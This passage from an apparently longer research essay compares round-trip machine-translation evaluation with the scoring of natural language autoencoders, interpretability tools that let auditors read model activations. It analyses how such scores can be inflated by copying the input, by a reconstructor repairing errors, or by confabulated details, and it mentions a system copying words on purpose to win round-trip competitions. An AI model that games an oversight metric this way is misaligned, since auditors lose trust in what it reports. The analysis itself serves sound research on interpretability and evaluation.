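The change of measure, not just newer translation systems, made a large difference to the results. Moon and colleagues also tested three language pairs with systems from 2012, before neural networks became standard in the field. On these, round-trip BLEU correlated with human judgment at 0.26 to 0.53, and BERTScore at 0.62 to 0.77. This suggests that Somers's choice of measures explains a good part of the early negative results.

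However, the averages hide some complete failures. When round trips from English were scored with BERTScore, the scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.95 for German and 0.97 for Kazakh, higher than for BLEU with a human reference. The correlation was only 0.47 for Czech, 0.34 for Lithuanian and 0.07 for Chinese, although BLEU with a reference reached about 0.9 or more for all three. With round-trip BLEU, the correlations for these three languages were negative, so the systems that people preferred tended to have worse round trips. From Chinese into English, round-trip BERTScore reached 0.91. Without human ratings, no one could have known that the method worked from Chinese into English but not from English into Chinese.

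Moon and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The correlation tends to be high where the competing systems differ greatly in quality, because it is easy to tell a good system from a terrible one. When they kept only the best few systems for each language pair, the correlations generally fell towards zero or below. The correlations for reference-based BLEU also fell, but usually more steadily. This is a serious limitation of round-trip scores in practice, because people usually have to choose among systems that are all fairly good.

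### How much the return system matters

If the return step can cause a bad result, the choice of return system should matter a great deal. Moon and colleagues tested this by sending the output of 22 English-to-German systems back through eight German-to-English systems. These included four stages of a system they trained themselves, to see how a poor return system affects the results. The table covers five of the eight return systems.

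| Return system | Its own BLEU score | Correlation, round-trip BLEU | Correlation, SBERT | Correlation, BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 47.0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Microsoft | 42.7 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Facebook's WMT19 system | 42.2 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Moon and colleagues' own, late in training | 39.0 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Moon and colleagues' own, early in training | 31.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |

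A weak return system badly damaged the BLEU-based scores but hardly affected SBERT. One reason is that a clumsy return translation changes the wording and word order more than the meaning, and it affects every sentence, whichever forward system produced the German. The ranking of the forward systems can then stay the same even though all the scores drop.

Google's system had the highest BLEU score, but Microsoft's gave higher correlations on every measure when used for the return translation. Facebook's system translated about as well as Microsoft's but did worse as a return system. Moon and colleagues suspect that systems trained on the competition's data sometimes correct errors when translating back, for example by restoring the missing part of a name, which makes bad forward systems harder to tell from good ones.

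This comparison covers only English and German, one of the pairs where round trips worked best. It does not show whether a different return system would have improved the poor result for Chinese.

### From whole systems to single sentences

The correlations so far compare whole systems, using each system's average score over a test set. The English writer with a Finnish letter needs to know whether that particular letter is right.

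Moon and colleagues also tested single sentences, counting how often the round-trip score and human ratings favored the same one of two translations. They report agreements minus disagreements, divided by the number of comparisons. Converted to percentages, round-trip BERTScore agreed with the human ratings 56% of the time for translations into English and 63% for translations out of English, where guessing would give 50%. For German-to-English and Russian-to-English, it did slightly worse than guessing. Single sentences are hard for any automatic measure to judge, and a version of BLEU that used human references agreed only 61% of the time into English and 68% out of English.

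The method that ranked systems with a correlation of 0.95 picked the better of two English-to-German translations only 60% of the time. A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose that all of a system's translations are equally good, that quality varies between systems with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the return trip adds random error to each sentence's score with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single sentence's score would then have a correlation of only about 0.10 with quality, but averaging over 2,000 sentences would shrink the random error to about 0.22 points and raise the correlation to about 0.98.

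Averaging removes only errors that vary randomly from sentence to sentence. If the return step consistently inflates the scores of one kind of translation, adding more sentences will not help. Such errors could explain a result like the one for Chinese, though Moon and colleagues did not establish the cause.

Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, found even less agreement on single sentences. They took 7,000 English sentences from Wikipedia, with German translations that professional translators had rated from 0 to 100, and used Google Translate to turn the German back into English. The round-trip scores' correlation with the human ratings was 0.05 using BLEU, 0.07 using the first sentence encoder they tried and 0.10 using another.

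In one case, the German translation of "He vacated the WWA Cruiserweight title" used a verb that normally means leaving a place or a person. The raters gave it 12.7 out of 100, which Crone and colleagues thought too harsh. The verb was translated back as "left", which is passable English, and the round-trip score was above average. In another case, the raters were clearly wrong to give 87 to a German sentence that did little more than repeat the name "Wakan Tanka". Its round-trip score was rightly very low. Errors in the human ratings therefore explain some of the poor correlation, but nobody knows how much.

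The same gap exists for NLAs, since FVE is also an average. Even if NLAs with higher FVE produced more faithful explanations overall, a high FVE would not guarantee that any particular explanation was faithful. Translation researchers discovered where their method failed only because they could compare its scores with human judgments of the forward translations.

### Round trips in current benchmarks

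Researchers have returned to round trips for testing large language models, mainly because other methods work badly for languages with little written material. Human references are scarce in languages such as Fijian and Dzongkha, and language models are unreliable judges of text in them. After a round trip, a language model acting as judge only has to compare two English texts.

*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Lost in Translation (LiT). A model translates each of 200 English texts through a chain of four languages, such as Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and back into English. The benchmark has eight such chains. A judge model then deducts points for errors, and a text passes if it scores at least 80. The best model passed 97% of the time on chains of widely used languages,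 but 59% of the time on the two chains that included languages such as Amharic and Guarani. The next best model passed 32% of the time on those two.

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests one language at a time to give each its own score. A model translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages, then translates them back in a separate request that does not include the original. Three judge models rate from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. On the harder half of the sentences, the average rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.88 for German and 0.29 for Fijian. Since the same model translates in both directions, a low score could come from poor writing in Fijian, poor reading of it, or both.

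Both groups checked their scores against human opinion, but neither check involved the intermediate translations. Burkert and colleagues asked three professional linguists to rate 300 round trips. The linguists' average rating correlated at 0.78 with the judge models' average, which is good agreement, since the linguists correlated with one another at only about 0.71. But the linguists saw only the English at each end, so their ratings support the judges' comparison of the two English texts but don't show whether the translation in between was any good.

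Skorobogat and colleagues compared round-trip scores with ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote on models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.94, but with only six model configurations, this means the two rankings are identical except for one swapped pair of neighbors. The scores came from simple round trips through seven languages, including French, German and Chinese, but no low-resource languages, for which the method is most attractive. The votes concern the models' answers in general, so they are at best indirect evidence about translation.

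The two groups answer Somers differently. Skorobogat and colleagues blame the early failures partly on older systems that copied words through untranslated, and they think modern models largely escape the classical objections. To test this, they wrote 60 sentences with traditional sources of trouble, such as idioms, ambiguous words and sudden changes of tone, and sent them through the same eight chains. The models ranked almost the same as on the main benchmark, with a correlation of 0.95. When the researchers inspected the outputs, they found that the stronger models often left an awkward phrase uncorrected to the end, so the mistake was still visible in the final English.

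The matching ranks are weak evidence, because both sets of scores come from round trips and could miss the same errors. The inspection is more relevant, but an error does not always show up when a system copies awkward wording faithfully. "Tit for tat" came back perfectly because Babelfish translated it literally in both directions. The longer chains may make this rarer, and idioms were the hardest category, with an average pass rate of 35%. Still, nobody scored the intermediate texts to find out how often a bad one led to a pass.

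Burkert and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out luck, or errors in the two directions that cancel out. They support the method by citing the correlations from Aiken and Park and from LiT, but neither comes from ratings of the forward translations in a round trip. Their scoring rules allow for paraphrase, so "raining heavily" gets full marks when the original was "raining cats and dogs". But a model that translated the idiom word for word in both directions would return the original sentence and also get full marks. Burkert and colleagues have kept all the intermediate translations, so bilingual readers could still check how often this happens.

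## Copying the input instead of describing it

A translation program could get a perfect round-trip score by copying its input. If it returned an English letter unchanged as the Finnish version, then returned it unchanged again as the English, the two English texts would match exactly. Real systems are not that bad, but many older ones copied single words. Babelfish translated "tit for tat" into Portuguese as "melharuco para o tat", leaving "tat" in English.

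### Untranslated words that come back intact

Early studies such as Somers's found round trips close to useless for evaluating machine translation. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, attribute this to systems copying words from the input. In their example, two systems translate an English sentence into German and back. One has no German for "reclassified" and "Biotech", so it leaves both words in English in both directions, and they match the original. The other translates "Biotech" as "Biotechnologie", which comes back as "Biotechnology". Both translations are good, but a measure that counts matching words, such as BLEU, treats "Biotechnology" as an error. The first system therefore scores higher on the round trip, even though the second scores higher when its German is compared with a human translation.

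A measure that compares meanings would hardly penalize "Biotechnology", but it would still give the first system full credit for two words it never translated.

To test the idea, Zhuo and colleagues built phrase-based translation systems, the usual kind before neural networks. These systems assemble their output from a phrase table, which lists short word sequences with possible translations and their probabilities. The researchers discarded entries below a probability cut-off, which made the table smaller and left more words unknown. They used five cut-offs, from 0.00005 to 0.5, to make five systems for each of six language directions. They ran each system twice, once copying unknown words into the output and once dropping them.

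The table shows how round-trip BLEU correlated with forward BLEU, which compares the forward translation with a human reference. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points fit a straight line. Kendall correlation uses only the order in which each score ranks the systems. It is 1 if the two scores rank every pair the same way and −1 if they rank every pair in opposite ways.

| Direction | Pearson, copying | Pearson, dropping | Kendall, copying | Kendall, dropping |
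|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.11 | 0.20 |
| English to German | −1.00 | 1.00 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| Czech to English | −0.99 | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| English to Czech | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 0.60 |
| French to English | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| English to French | −0.90 | 0.99 | −0.40 | 1.00 |

The Pearson correlations are strong, but each is computed from only five systems, and the Kendall correlations are much weaker. For German to English without copying, the Pearson correlation is 1.00 but the Kendall correlation is 0.20, so the two scores agree on the order of about six out of ten pairs of systems. For French to English with copying, the two correlations have opposite signs. The two measures can differ this much when one or two systems score far from the rest, because those outliers can dominate the Pearson correlation even when the other systems are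 in nearly random order.

The design also makes an extreme result likely. The five systems differ only in the size of their phrase tables. As the table shrinks, a system that copies will probably translate less and return more of the original, so its forward score falls while its round-trip score rises. A system that drops unknown words loses them in both directions, so both scores fall. Zhuo and colleagues got a similar result when they created 17 artificial systems by randomly deleting between 0% and 80% of the words from Google's translations. Round-trip scores ranked all 17 correctly in each of three language pairs, but deletion lowers both scores, because a word deleted from the translation cannot be recovered when the text is translated back into the original language.

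The experiment therefore shows that copying can make a useful round-trip score misleading, but not that copying caused the early failures. Somers found correlations far from −1 for five unrelated web services. Copying probably contributed to those results, along with the crude measures.

### Neural systems copy less

Zhuo and colleagues measured what share of the words in each sentence reappeared unchanged in the translation. A phrase-based system copied 17% of the words from German into English and 21% from English into German, while the neural system mBART50 copied a little over 9% in each direction. The phrase-based system had a cut-off of 0.4, near the top of the range, so it probably copied more than most. Most of the words mBART50 copied were proper names spelled the same in both languages, which a good translator would also copy.

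With less copying, round-trip scores rose and fell with forward scores. Zhuo and colleagues tested two neural systems on 380 language directions, using automatic scores against human references. The correlation was between 0.53 and 0.93, depending on the system and the measure. It rose to between 0.88 and 0.96 when the round trip started in the target language. For an English-to-Finnish system, that means translating a Finnish text into English and back, then comparing the result with the original Finnish. One likely reason for the higher correlation, which Zhuo and colleagues point out, is that the English-to-Finnish step then comes last. Another is that both scores now compare Finnish with Finnish, and automatic scores run higher in some languages than in others. This kind of round trip can test a system, but it can't check the translation of a particular letter written in English, because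 it starts from a Finnish text.

These correlations compare one system's results across many languages, so they may largely show that a system does well on both tests in the languages it handles best. People choosing a system need to compare several on one language pair. For that, Zhuo and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts the forward score from the two round-trip scores:

predicted forward score = w₁ × (round trip from language A) + w₂ × (round trip from language B) + constant

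They fitted the weights on mBART50 alone, then used the formula on five neural systems translating news in ten directions. The predictions correlated with the true forward scores at 0.87 on average. With only the round trip from the source language, the average correlation was 0.58. For English to Chinese, where Moon and colleagues had also found almost no correlation, it was 0.19. On biomedical texts, the correlation using both round trips was 0.50 on average and 0.02 for English to Chinese.

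Removing the heavy copiers eliminates an error that would otherwise favor the worst systems, but it does not make round trips reliable in every respect.

### Exposing copiers with other systems' return translations

Somebody could also copy on purpose, to win a competition judged by round trips. Zhuo and colleagues' defense, X-Check, sends each system's forward translation back through every competitor's return system and averages the results. If Fᵢ is the forward system under test, B₁ to B_M are the M return systems, and f is the quality predicted by comparing the returned text with the original x, then

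score of Fᵢ = average over j of f(Bⱼ(Fᵢ(x)), x)

Every forward system now faces the same return systems, so a copier gains nothing from being paired with a partner that shares its gaps.

The test mixed three to five ordinary neural systems with one or two phrase-based copiers, in four language directions. When there were two copiers and each system translated its own output back, the round-trip scores never identified the copiers, and their correlation with forward quality was between −0.30 and −0.40. X-Check identified both copiers every time, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.98. Much of that correlation probably comes from separating two very poor systems from the rest, since the Kendall correlations were only 0.55 to 0.70. With five ordinary systems and no copiers, X-Check did slightly worse than the simple method.

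X-Check also relies on the other return systems treating a copied word differently. A German-to-English system that leaves English words unchanged would return "reclassified" intact, no matter which system had failed to translate it.

### Why a quotation can rebuild an activation

Šekrst and Geld explain that an ordinary autoencoder usually has an internal code smaller than its input, because a network with a code of the same size could copy the input. An NLA's input is a vector and its code is text, so the verbalizer has no simple way to copy the vector, but it could copy the passage that the target model was reading.

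Copying the passage into the explanation would work very well. The target computed the activation from the passage, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that computed it, so it can learn to repeat the computation when given the same passage. A forum post, *Why wouldn’t the analytical optimum of Natural Language Autoencoders just be regurgitating the context?*, concludes that an ideal NLA would repeat its context if its verbalizer and reconstructor were about as capable as the target. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had thought this failure might happen, and call it input inversion.

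In the case of the English messages answered in Russian, the verbalizer could have quoted the user's message without mentioning Russian. The reconstructor comes from the same model, so it might have made the same spurious link to Russian while reading the quotation and included that link in the rebuilt activation. The score would then have been excellent, but the auditors would have received only a message they already had. They would not have seen the link to Russian, because it would have been made inside the reconstructor, where they could not read it.

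A correct quotation of the input is in ordinary language, is accurate about the text, and gives the reconstructor enough to rebuild the activation. But it doesn't describe how the model interpreted the passage. Checking the explanation's claims against the text would not expose this omission, because every claim would pass.

### An NLA trained to quote

In a test described in a LessWrong comment, the warm start taught an NLA to quote the last 64 tokens of the text instead of summarizing it. The reconstructor then reached an FVE of 0.81 when it read the true 64 tokens. The baseline NLA, trained on ordinary summaries, reached about 0.67 after reinforcement learning. Accurate quotation therefore scored higher than the descriptions that full training produced.

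The verbalizer couldn't quote accurately, though, because it saw only the activation. Right after the warm start, its attempts gave a round-trip FVE of 0.19, against 0.35 for the baseline. Reinforcement learning then raised the quoting NLA's FVE to 0.67, level with the baseline, which was by then also at 0.67, but most of what it wrote was still invented.

One text described a web developer warning a public television network that another developer was cheating it. The verbalizer produced a bland passage about how hard it is to find a good web developer, and ended on the right word, "a". For a passage from Aristophanes on learning from one's enemies, it wrote mock-antique prose about friendship and correctly ended with "better for". Both outputs imitate the text, with roughly the right subject or tone and the right last word, and they scored as well as the baseline's descriptions. The experiment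 was quick, and the commenter has little confidence in the exact figures.

Other work suggests why the quotations were so poor. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained models to recover a text from activations. Given the activations from every token, the models recovered the text nearly word for word. Given a single activation, they often produced text that was similar in meaning and structure but inexact, and BLEU scores were about 13 for one model and 6 for another, on a scale that runs to 100. An NLA normally reads a single activation, so it usually lacks the information needed to quote a long passage exactly.

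The verbalizer may still write as if it could see the text. In their prompt for the warm-start summaries, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues invited Claude to include "specific - and relevant - textual examples inline". Claude could see the text and quote it correctly, but the verbalizer learned to put words in quotation marks without seeing it. This may be one reason why explanations contain so many invented quotations.

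### How much ordinary NLAs copy

The last token is easier to copy than the rest. In an example from Bazzani and Mossing, a text mentions Cornell gift cards and a Korean language program, and breaks off after "raise awareness of". The explanation places the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago, and includes several invented quotations. But these quotations keep ending in "awareness of", the text's actual last words.

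Those final words strongly affect the score. *some observations about nla explanations*, a forum post, reports that removing an explanation's last paragraph, the one about the final token, hurts reconstruction far more than removing the other two. Zhang and Turner's results support this. They trained an NLA on last paragraphs alone, and its FVE was only 0.03 below the full version's despite a shorter training run. The paragraphs about subject and style, which a reader would probably find more informative, seem to have added little to the score.

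This does not mean that naming the last word earns almost the whole score, because an explanation's last paragraph usually also describes the sentence containing that word and guesses what comes next. Those guesses may contain information about the model's expectations, which a pure quotation would not.

Bazzani and Mossing measured copying more directly. They trained an NLA whose verbalizer reads the activations at 12 consecutive positions, while the reconstructor still rebuilds only the last one. This NLA's explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens of the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. An activation usually holds a lot of information about its own token, so the verbalizer could probably copy the 12 tokens from their activations.

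They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64, against about 0.8 for the 12-position NLA. A reader who saw only the NLA's score could therefore not tell whether most of it came from a short quotation. Bazzani and Mossing do not think copying is a major problem yet, because the 12-position NLA did better than the ordinary one at revealing when a book was written. On their other tests it showed no clear difference, apart from a slow start at revealing secret words. This is reasonable evidence that copying had not displaced the useful content, though they trained only two versions of this NLA.

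A verbalizer can also restate the input without quoting it. Denamganaï describes work by Audrey Anurin on released NLAs, which found that one model's reconstructor can use explanations written by another model's verbalizer. The swap loses roughly 20% to 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Anurin concludes that much of the reconstruction comes from "common-sense summaries of the preceding prompt". If any capable model could write the summary from the prompt, an auditor could get it without looking inside the model, just as with a quotation. A version of X-Check for NLAs would not expose the problem either, because any reconstructor that reads English could use the summary. Denamganaï accepts that this also limits what the perfect score in the matching test on 40 conversations shows, since a summary of each conversation would have been enough to tell them apart.

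### Reasons to be less worried

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that explanations sometimes quote whole sentences, but that quotation does not dominate. They point out that explanations are under 500 tokens, shorter than the training contexts, so an explanation can't contain the whole input. They suggest that, with limited room, a description of the model's processing may help the reconstructor more than another quotation would. They also warn that heavier training could change this.

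The length limit is the weaker part of this reply. An NLA doesn't need to copy the whole context, because recent tokens account for so much of the activation. In the experiments above, the last 12 tokens gave an FVE of 0.64 and the last 64 gave 0.81, though for different NLAs. A 500-token explanation has ample room for 64 copied tokens. Copying seems to be limited because the verbalizer has only one activation to copy from, and quotation grew fourfold when Bazzani and Mossing relaxed that restriction. Giving verbalizers more information will probably lead to more copying.

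Some copying is also correct. If an activation is taken at an unfinished "Joseon", a good explanation should contain the name, just as a good German translation keeps the name of an English company. A verbalizer penalized for every shared word would have to describe names, numbers and the last word of the text without using them. The amount of copied text is therefore a poor measure of quality by itself. A more useful measure is how much of the score the copied text could produce alone.

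### A copy-only baseline

Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor for 12 bare tokens suggests a practical rule: report the FVE of a plain copy beside the FVE of the explanations. The baseline built into FVE, the average activation, is very easy to beat. The same calculation can use the copy as the baseline:

gain over copying = 1 − (1 − FVE of the NLA) / (1 − FVE of the copy)

For the 12-position NLA, this is 1 − 0.20/0.36, or about 0.44, so its explanations left about 44% less error than copying 12 tokens did. For the baseline NLA in the LessWrong comment, measured against a true copy of 64 tokens, it is 1 − 0.33/0.19, or about −0.74, so the explanations left about 74% more error than the copy did.

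A negative result means the score gives no reason to think the explanation contains anything beyond the 64 tokens. The explanation may still be true and useful, since the verbalizer never had those tokens.

To find out how much of a score quotation could explain, researchers should use a copy about as long as the passages that the explanations actually quote, which is 11 or 12 tokens for the 12-position NLA and about three for the ordinary one. Longer copies make the baseline harder to beat, and eventually impossible, because a reconstructor that reads the whole context could in principle recompute the activation exactly. Researchers could report results for two or three lengths with little extra work, since the copy-only reconstructor doesn't depend on the verbalizer and one set of baselines would work for every NLA trained on the same model and layer.

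If explanations score higher than a short copy of the input, they carry information missing from the copied tokens, but that information may still come from earlier in the text. The same problem affects activation oracles, related models that answer questions about an activation. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that these models are hard to evaluate because they may work out the text from the activation and answer from that text.

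To get around this, researchers can keep the text the same and change the model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used versions of four base models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, "moon", "ship" or "snow", without ever saying it. Each verbalizer was trained only on the original base model. The explanations still named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, and one text produced three different answers, depending on which version processed it. A verbalizer that only copied the text would have given the same answer each time.

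## When the encoder and decoder share the same assumptions

Suppose an English news report mentions Kim Jong Un, and a translation system shortens the name to "Kim" in German. A second system translates the German back into English and writes "Kim Jong Un". The two English texts match, so the round trip looks perfect, even though the German reader sees only the most common surname in Korea. Moon and colleagues give this sequence of names as an example of how the second system might hide a fault in the first system's translation.

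The return system can restore the name because the German sentence is not its only source of information. In effect, it looks for the most probable English sentence x given the German sentence z, and by Bayes' rule

P(x | z) is proportional to P(z | x) × P(x)

The first factor on the right measures how well the German fits the English sentence, and the second measures how likely the English sentence is regardless of the German. Recent news often uses the full name in sentences about North Korea, so a system trained on it gives a high P(x) to the version with "Jong Un" even if the German leaves it out. The return system can repair errors in the same way. If the German text dated the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1998, a return system with enough general knowledge might write 1989.

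Moon and colleagues suspect that Facebook's return system did worse than Microsoft's because of repair. If so, the forward systems' scores should be closer together with Facebook's system. With BERTScore, the variance of the 22 scores was smaller with Facebook's system (0.000127) than with Microsoft's (0.000207). But the smallest variance, 0.000091, came from a system at an early stage of training, which probably repaired very little, and with SBERT the variances for Microsoft and Facebook were almost equal. Moon and colleagues did not count repairs in the translations, so their results show that repair is possible but not how common it is.

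### What the two halves of an NLA have in common

The two halves of an NLA share much more than two translation systems, which may have some training data in common. Both halves start as copies of the target model, with the same facts and associations, and both are warm-started on the same kind of model-written summaries. In their own training runs, Lek and colleagues used separate documents for each half at this stage, which keeps the halves from memorizing the same summaries but not from learning the same summarizing habits. After the warm start, the halves train only with each other.

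Shared knowledge can be useful because it allows explanations to be shorter. Two historians can discuss a Joseon chronicle in fewer words than a historian needs with a stranger, because both know that such texts are formal and mention many kings. An explanation containing the phrase "Joseon court chronicle" can likewise leave the reconstructor to fill in the formal style. But the reconstructor can also correct the explanation's mistakes, and then the score no longer reflects them.

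### How the reconstructor treats unreliable words

If we ignore the rescaling to length 1, the reconstructor's best output for an explanation is the average of the activations that produce that explanation. This determines how much the reconstructor relies on each detail in the explanation.

Take a detail with 100 equally likely values, such as which king a passage is about. King k shifts the activation by a vector vₖ of length a, and the 100 shifts add up to zero. The explanation names the right king with probability p and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. When it names king k, the average shift is

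p × vₖ + (1 − p)/99 × (sum of the other 99 shifts) = w × vₖ, where w = (100p − 1)/99

because the other 99 shifts add up to −vₖ. The reconstructor therefore moves only a fraction w of the way towards the king it reads about, and it recovers a share w² of the variance that comes from this detail.

| How often the explanation names the right king | Weight w | Share of the detail's variance recovered |
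|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 90% | 0.90 | 81% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 24% |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 1% (guessing) | 0 | 0% |

With two possible values instead of 100, the same reasoning gives the earlier error of 4p(1 − p)a², and a statement that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right. With 100 values, a wrong name chosen at random rules out only one king. An explanation that is always wrong therefore recovers only about 0.01% of the variance, and the reconstructor does best by almost ignoring the name.

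This also weakens the verbalizer's incentive to get the name right. Naming the right king instead of a wrong one lowers the squared error by 1.8a² if explanations are usually right (p = 90%), but by only 0.18a² if they are usually wrong (p = 10%). Details that are unreliable after the warm start will therefore tend to stay unreliable, because the reconstructor discounts them, which removes most of the reward for improving them. Leaving the name out would hardly affect the reconstruction, but the warm start taught the verbalizer to give specific examples, and the KL penalty discourages it from stopping.

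### How every detail can be wrong at an FVE of 0.70

An example with invented numbers shows how this can affect the overall score. Suppose that 35% of the variance in the activations comes from the theme of the text, 35% from the final token, 10% from specific details such as names and dates, and 20% from things that no explanation mentions. Suppose also that the verbalizer always gets the theme and the final token right.

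| Source of variance | Share | Recovered if every detail is wrong | Recovered if every detail is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theme | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Final token | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Specific details | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Everything else | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| FVE | | 0.70 | 0.80 |

An explanation with one claim about the theme, one about the final token and eight about details would then be 80% false at an FVE of 0.70. If the verbalizer learned to get half the details right, the FVE would rise only to about 0.72, based on the previous table. That gain would be easy to miss because it is smaller than the unexplained gap between two ordinary NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, which were apparently trained the same way but ended at 0.70 and 0.67.

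Real activations do not divide so neatly, but the NLA trained only on last paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67, which suggests that a few pieces of information can account for most of a score. Denamganaï cites a result from Chalnev that supports this. Chalnev's explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but choosing one item from 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, which the theme and the last word could easily supply. Chalnev took the result as a sign that the cycle was working, not that the descriptions were good, and simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

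### Warm starts with irrelevant or false summaries

Zhang and Turner used Qwen2.5-7B to test what happens to different kinds of bad text during training. They ran Anthropic's released code with 20,000 documents instead of 100,000, and changed only the summaries that Claude wrote for the warm start. Their ordinary NLA reached an FVE of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75.

One set of summaries always ended with the sentence about destroying Carthage, and reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. Zhang and Turner then tried something harder to remove by asking Claude to work a love of Carthage into every statement, which produced phrases such as "List-completion momentum, like Carthage's legendary merchant networks". Carthage still appeared in 9% of the explanations after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. At the end of training, after 780 steps, two explanations in 1,000 mentioned it.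 Neither expressed any affection for Carthage, and one referred to Carthage College.

These results count in favor of the score. A language model that writes summaries may have opinions, and an auditor would not want to mistake them for the target model's. Reconstruction training removed an attitude unrelated to the activations, even when it ran through the whole text. But it did so because the words took up space without helping the reconstructor, not because they were false. A true sentence that never varied, such as "this is a text", would be just as useless to the reconstructor. A false statement that varies with the text can help the reconstructor, and training does not penalize it for being false.

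The false summaries were of this kind. Zhang and Turner told Claude to identify the features a model would use for prediction, then write related but entirely false nonsense instead of stating them. When the text was an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that arpilleras came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages and that the workshop required silk, glue, scissors and plastic. Claude also correctly quoted the text's last word, "wheat".

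Reinforcement learning then doubled the FVE of the NLA trained on these summaries, almost to the ordinary NLA's level, but raised the share of its claims that were true by less than one percentage point. Nearly all of the FVE gain therefore came from something other than a higher share of true claims.

The improvement may have come from the last word, which Claude usually quoted correctly, or from a pattern in the falsehoods that the reconstructor could learn. Zhang and Turner compare such a pattern to subliminal learning. In that effect, a language model prompted to love a certain animal writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers comes to prefer the same animal.

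This pattern may have a simple explanation. Claude's false details had to be related to the real features, so anyone who read about silk, scissors and Portuguese fishing villages could guess that the text was about a traditional textile craft. The reconstructor could recover the theme in the same way. One of Zhang and Turner's measurements supports this. After the warm start, the verbalizer's prediction loss, which measures how badly it predicts each word of Claude's summaries, was 1.43 for the false summaries and 1.39 for the ordinary ones. The false summaries were therefore almost as predictable from the activations as the ordinary ones, which would be surprising if Claude had invented them without regard to the text. Zhang and Turner say they don't understand this result, and some of the similarity may reflect the summaries' shared fixed format.

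The two explanations are compatible, and the trained NLAs' output fits both. One test passage recommended manual resistance exercises after a set on a squat machine and broke off at "exer". The ordinary NLA described marketing for rehabilitation equipment for elderly people. The falsely trained one described a book on exercise for rehabilitation programs. Both recovered "exer" and the general subject but got nearly everything else wrong.

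The experiments are limited to one small, fairly old model with little training data, and the shares of true claims depend on the judgment of another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Zhang and Turner told the judge to give partial credit generously but score nonsensical claims zero, so some of the low scores may reflect garbled writing as well as false content. Larger models may do better, since Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE, 0.61, but a much larger share of true claims.

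### Deleting true and false claims

If false details barely help the reconstructor, deleting them should raise the reconstruction error only slightly, and less than deleting true claims would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on the NLA for Opus 4.6. Claude Haiku 4.5 divided explanations into claims and judged each one against the source text. The researchers then deleted one claim at a time and measured how much the error rose.

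On average, deleting a true claim raised reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. This counts in favor of reconstruction, since the reconstructor had neither the source text nor any information about which claims were true. But the pattern was noisy in individual explanations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

Some of the noise probably arises because the reconstructor can fill in missing claims. If an explanation mentions Korea, a dynasty and a royal chronicle, the reconstructor can infer any one of these from the other two, so deleting a true claim may barely change the reconstruction score. The average difference between the effects of deleting true and false claims is also hard to interpret. Claims about the theme are true more often than claims about details, and the theme probably accounts for more of the activation.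 True claims might therefore affect the score more simply because more of them are about the theme. Comparing true details only with false details would be a fairer test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that further training might be expected to reduce false claims, because true claims help reconstruction more, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. The vanishing incentive in the example of the kings is one possible reason. In Lek and colleagues' training runs, FVE correlated with the index of unsupported claims and bad writing at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Two quantities that both rise during training will nearly always correlate strongly, so we can't conclude from these correlations that better reconstruction causes confabulation.

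### Whose knowledge is in the explanation?

A verbalizer can also add information that it has and the target lacks. Suppose an activation contains a person's name, Alice, and little else. The verbalizer might write that Alice comes from Spain because people with her surname often do. A reconstructor with the same associations can still recover the name, so the added claim lowers the reconstruction score little or not at all, even if the target has no information about where Alice comes from.

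*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests for this problem with two older methods. LIT trains a model to answer questions about another model's activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model without any special training. Li and colleagues first showed that a common benchmark, made up of questions about facts such as a country's currency, could not detect the problem. A Llama model that saw only the text, with no activations, answered 64% of the questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38%.

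They then trained target models on biographies of invented people, which the verbalizer had never seen. In one version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names. In another, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people. In the third, they invented the attributes too. The table shows how often each method gave the right country of origin.

| What the target had learned | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
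|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people with typical attributes | 36% | 72% | 17% |
| The same people with shuffled attributes | 2% | 3% | 9% |
| Invented people with made-up attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT appeared to work well when the verbalizer could guess the answer from the name. Its accuracy collapsed when the target had learned shuffled facts that no longer matched the stereotype. Verbalizers given this target's activations produced answers that matched the original attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

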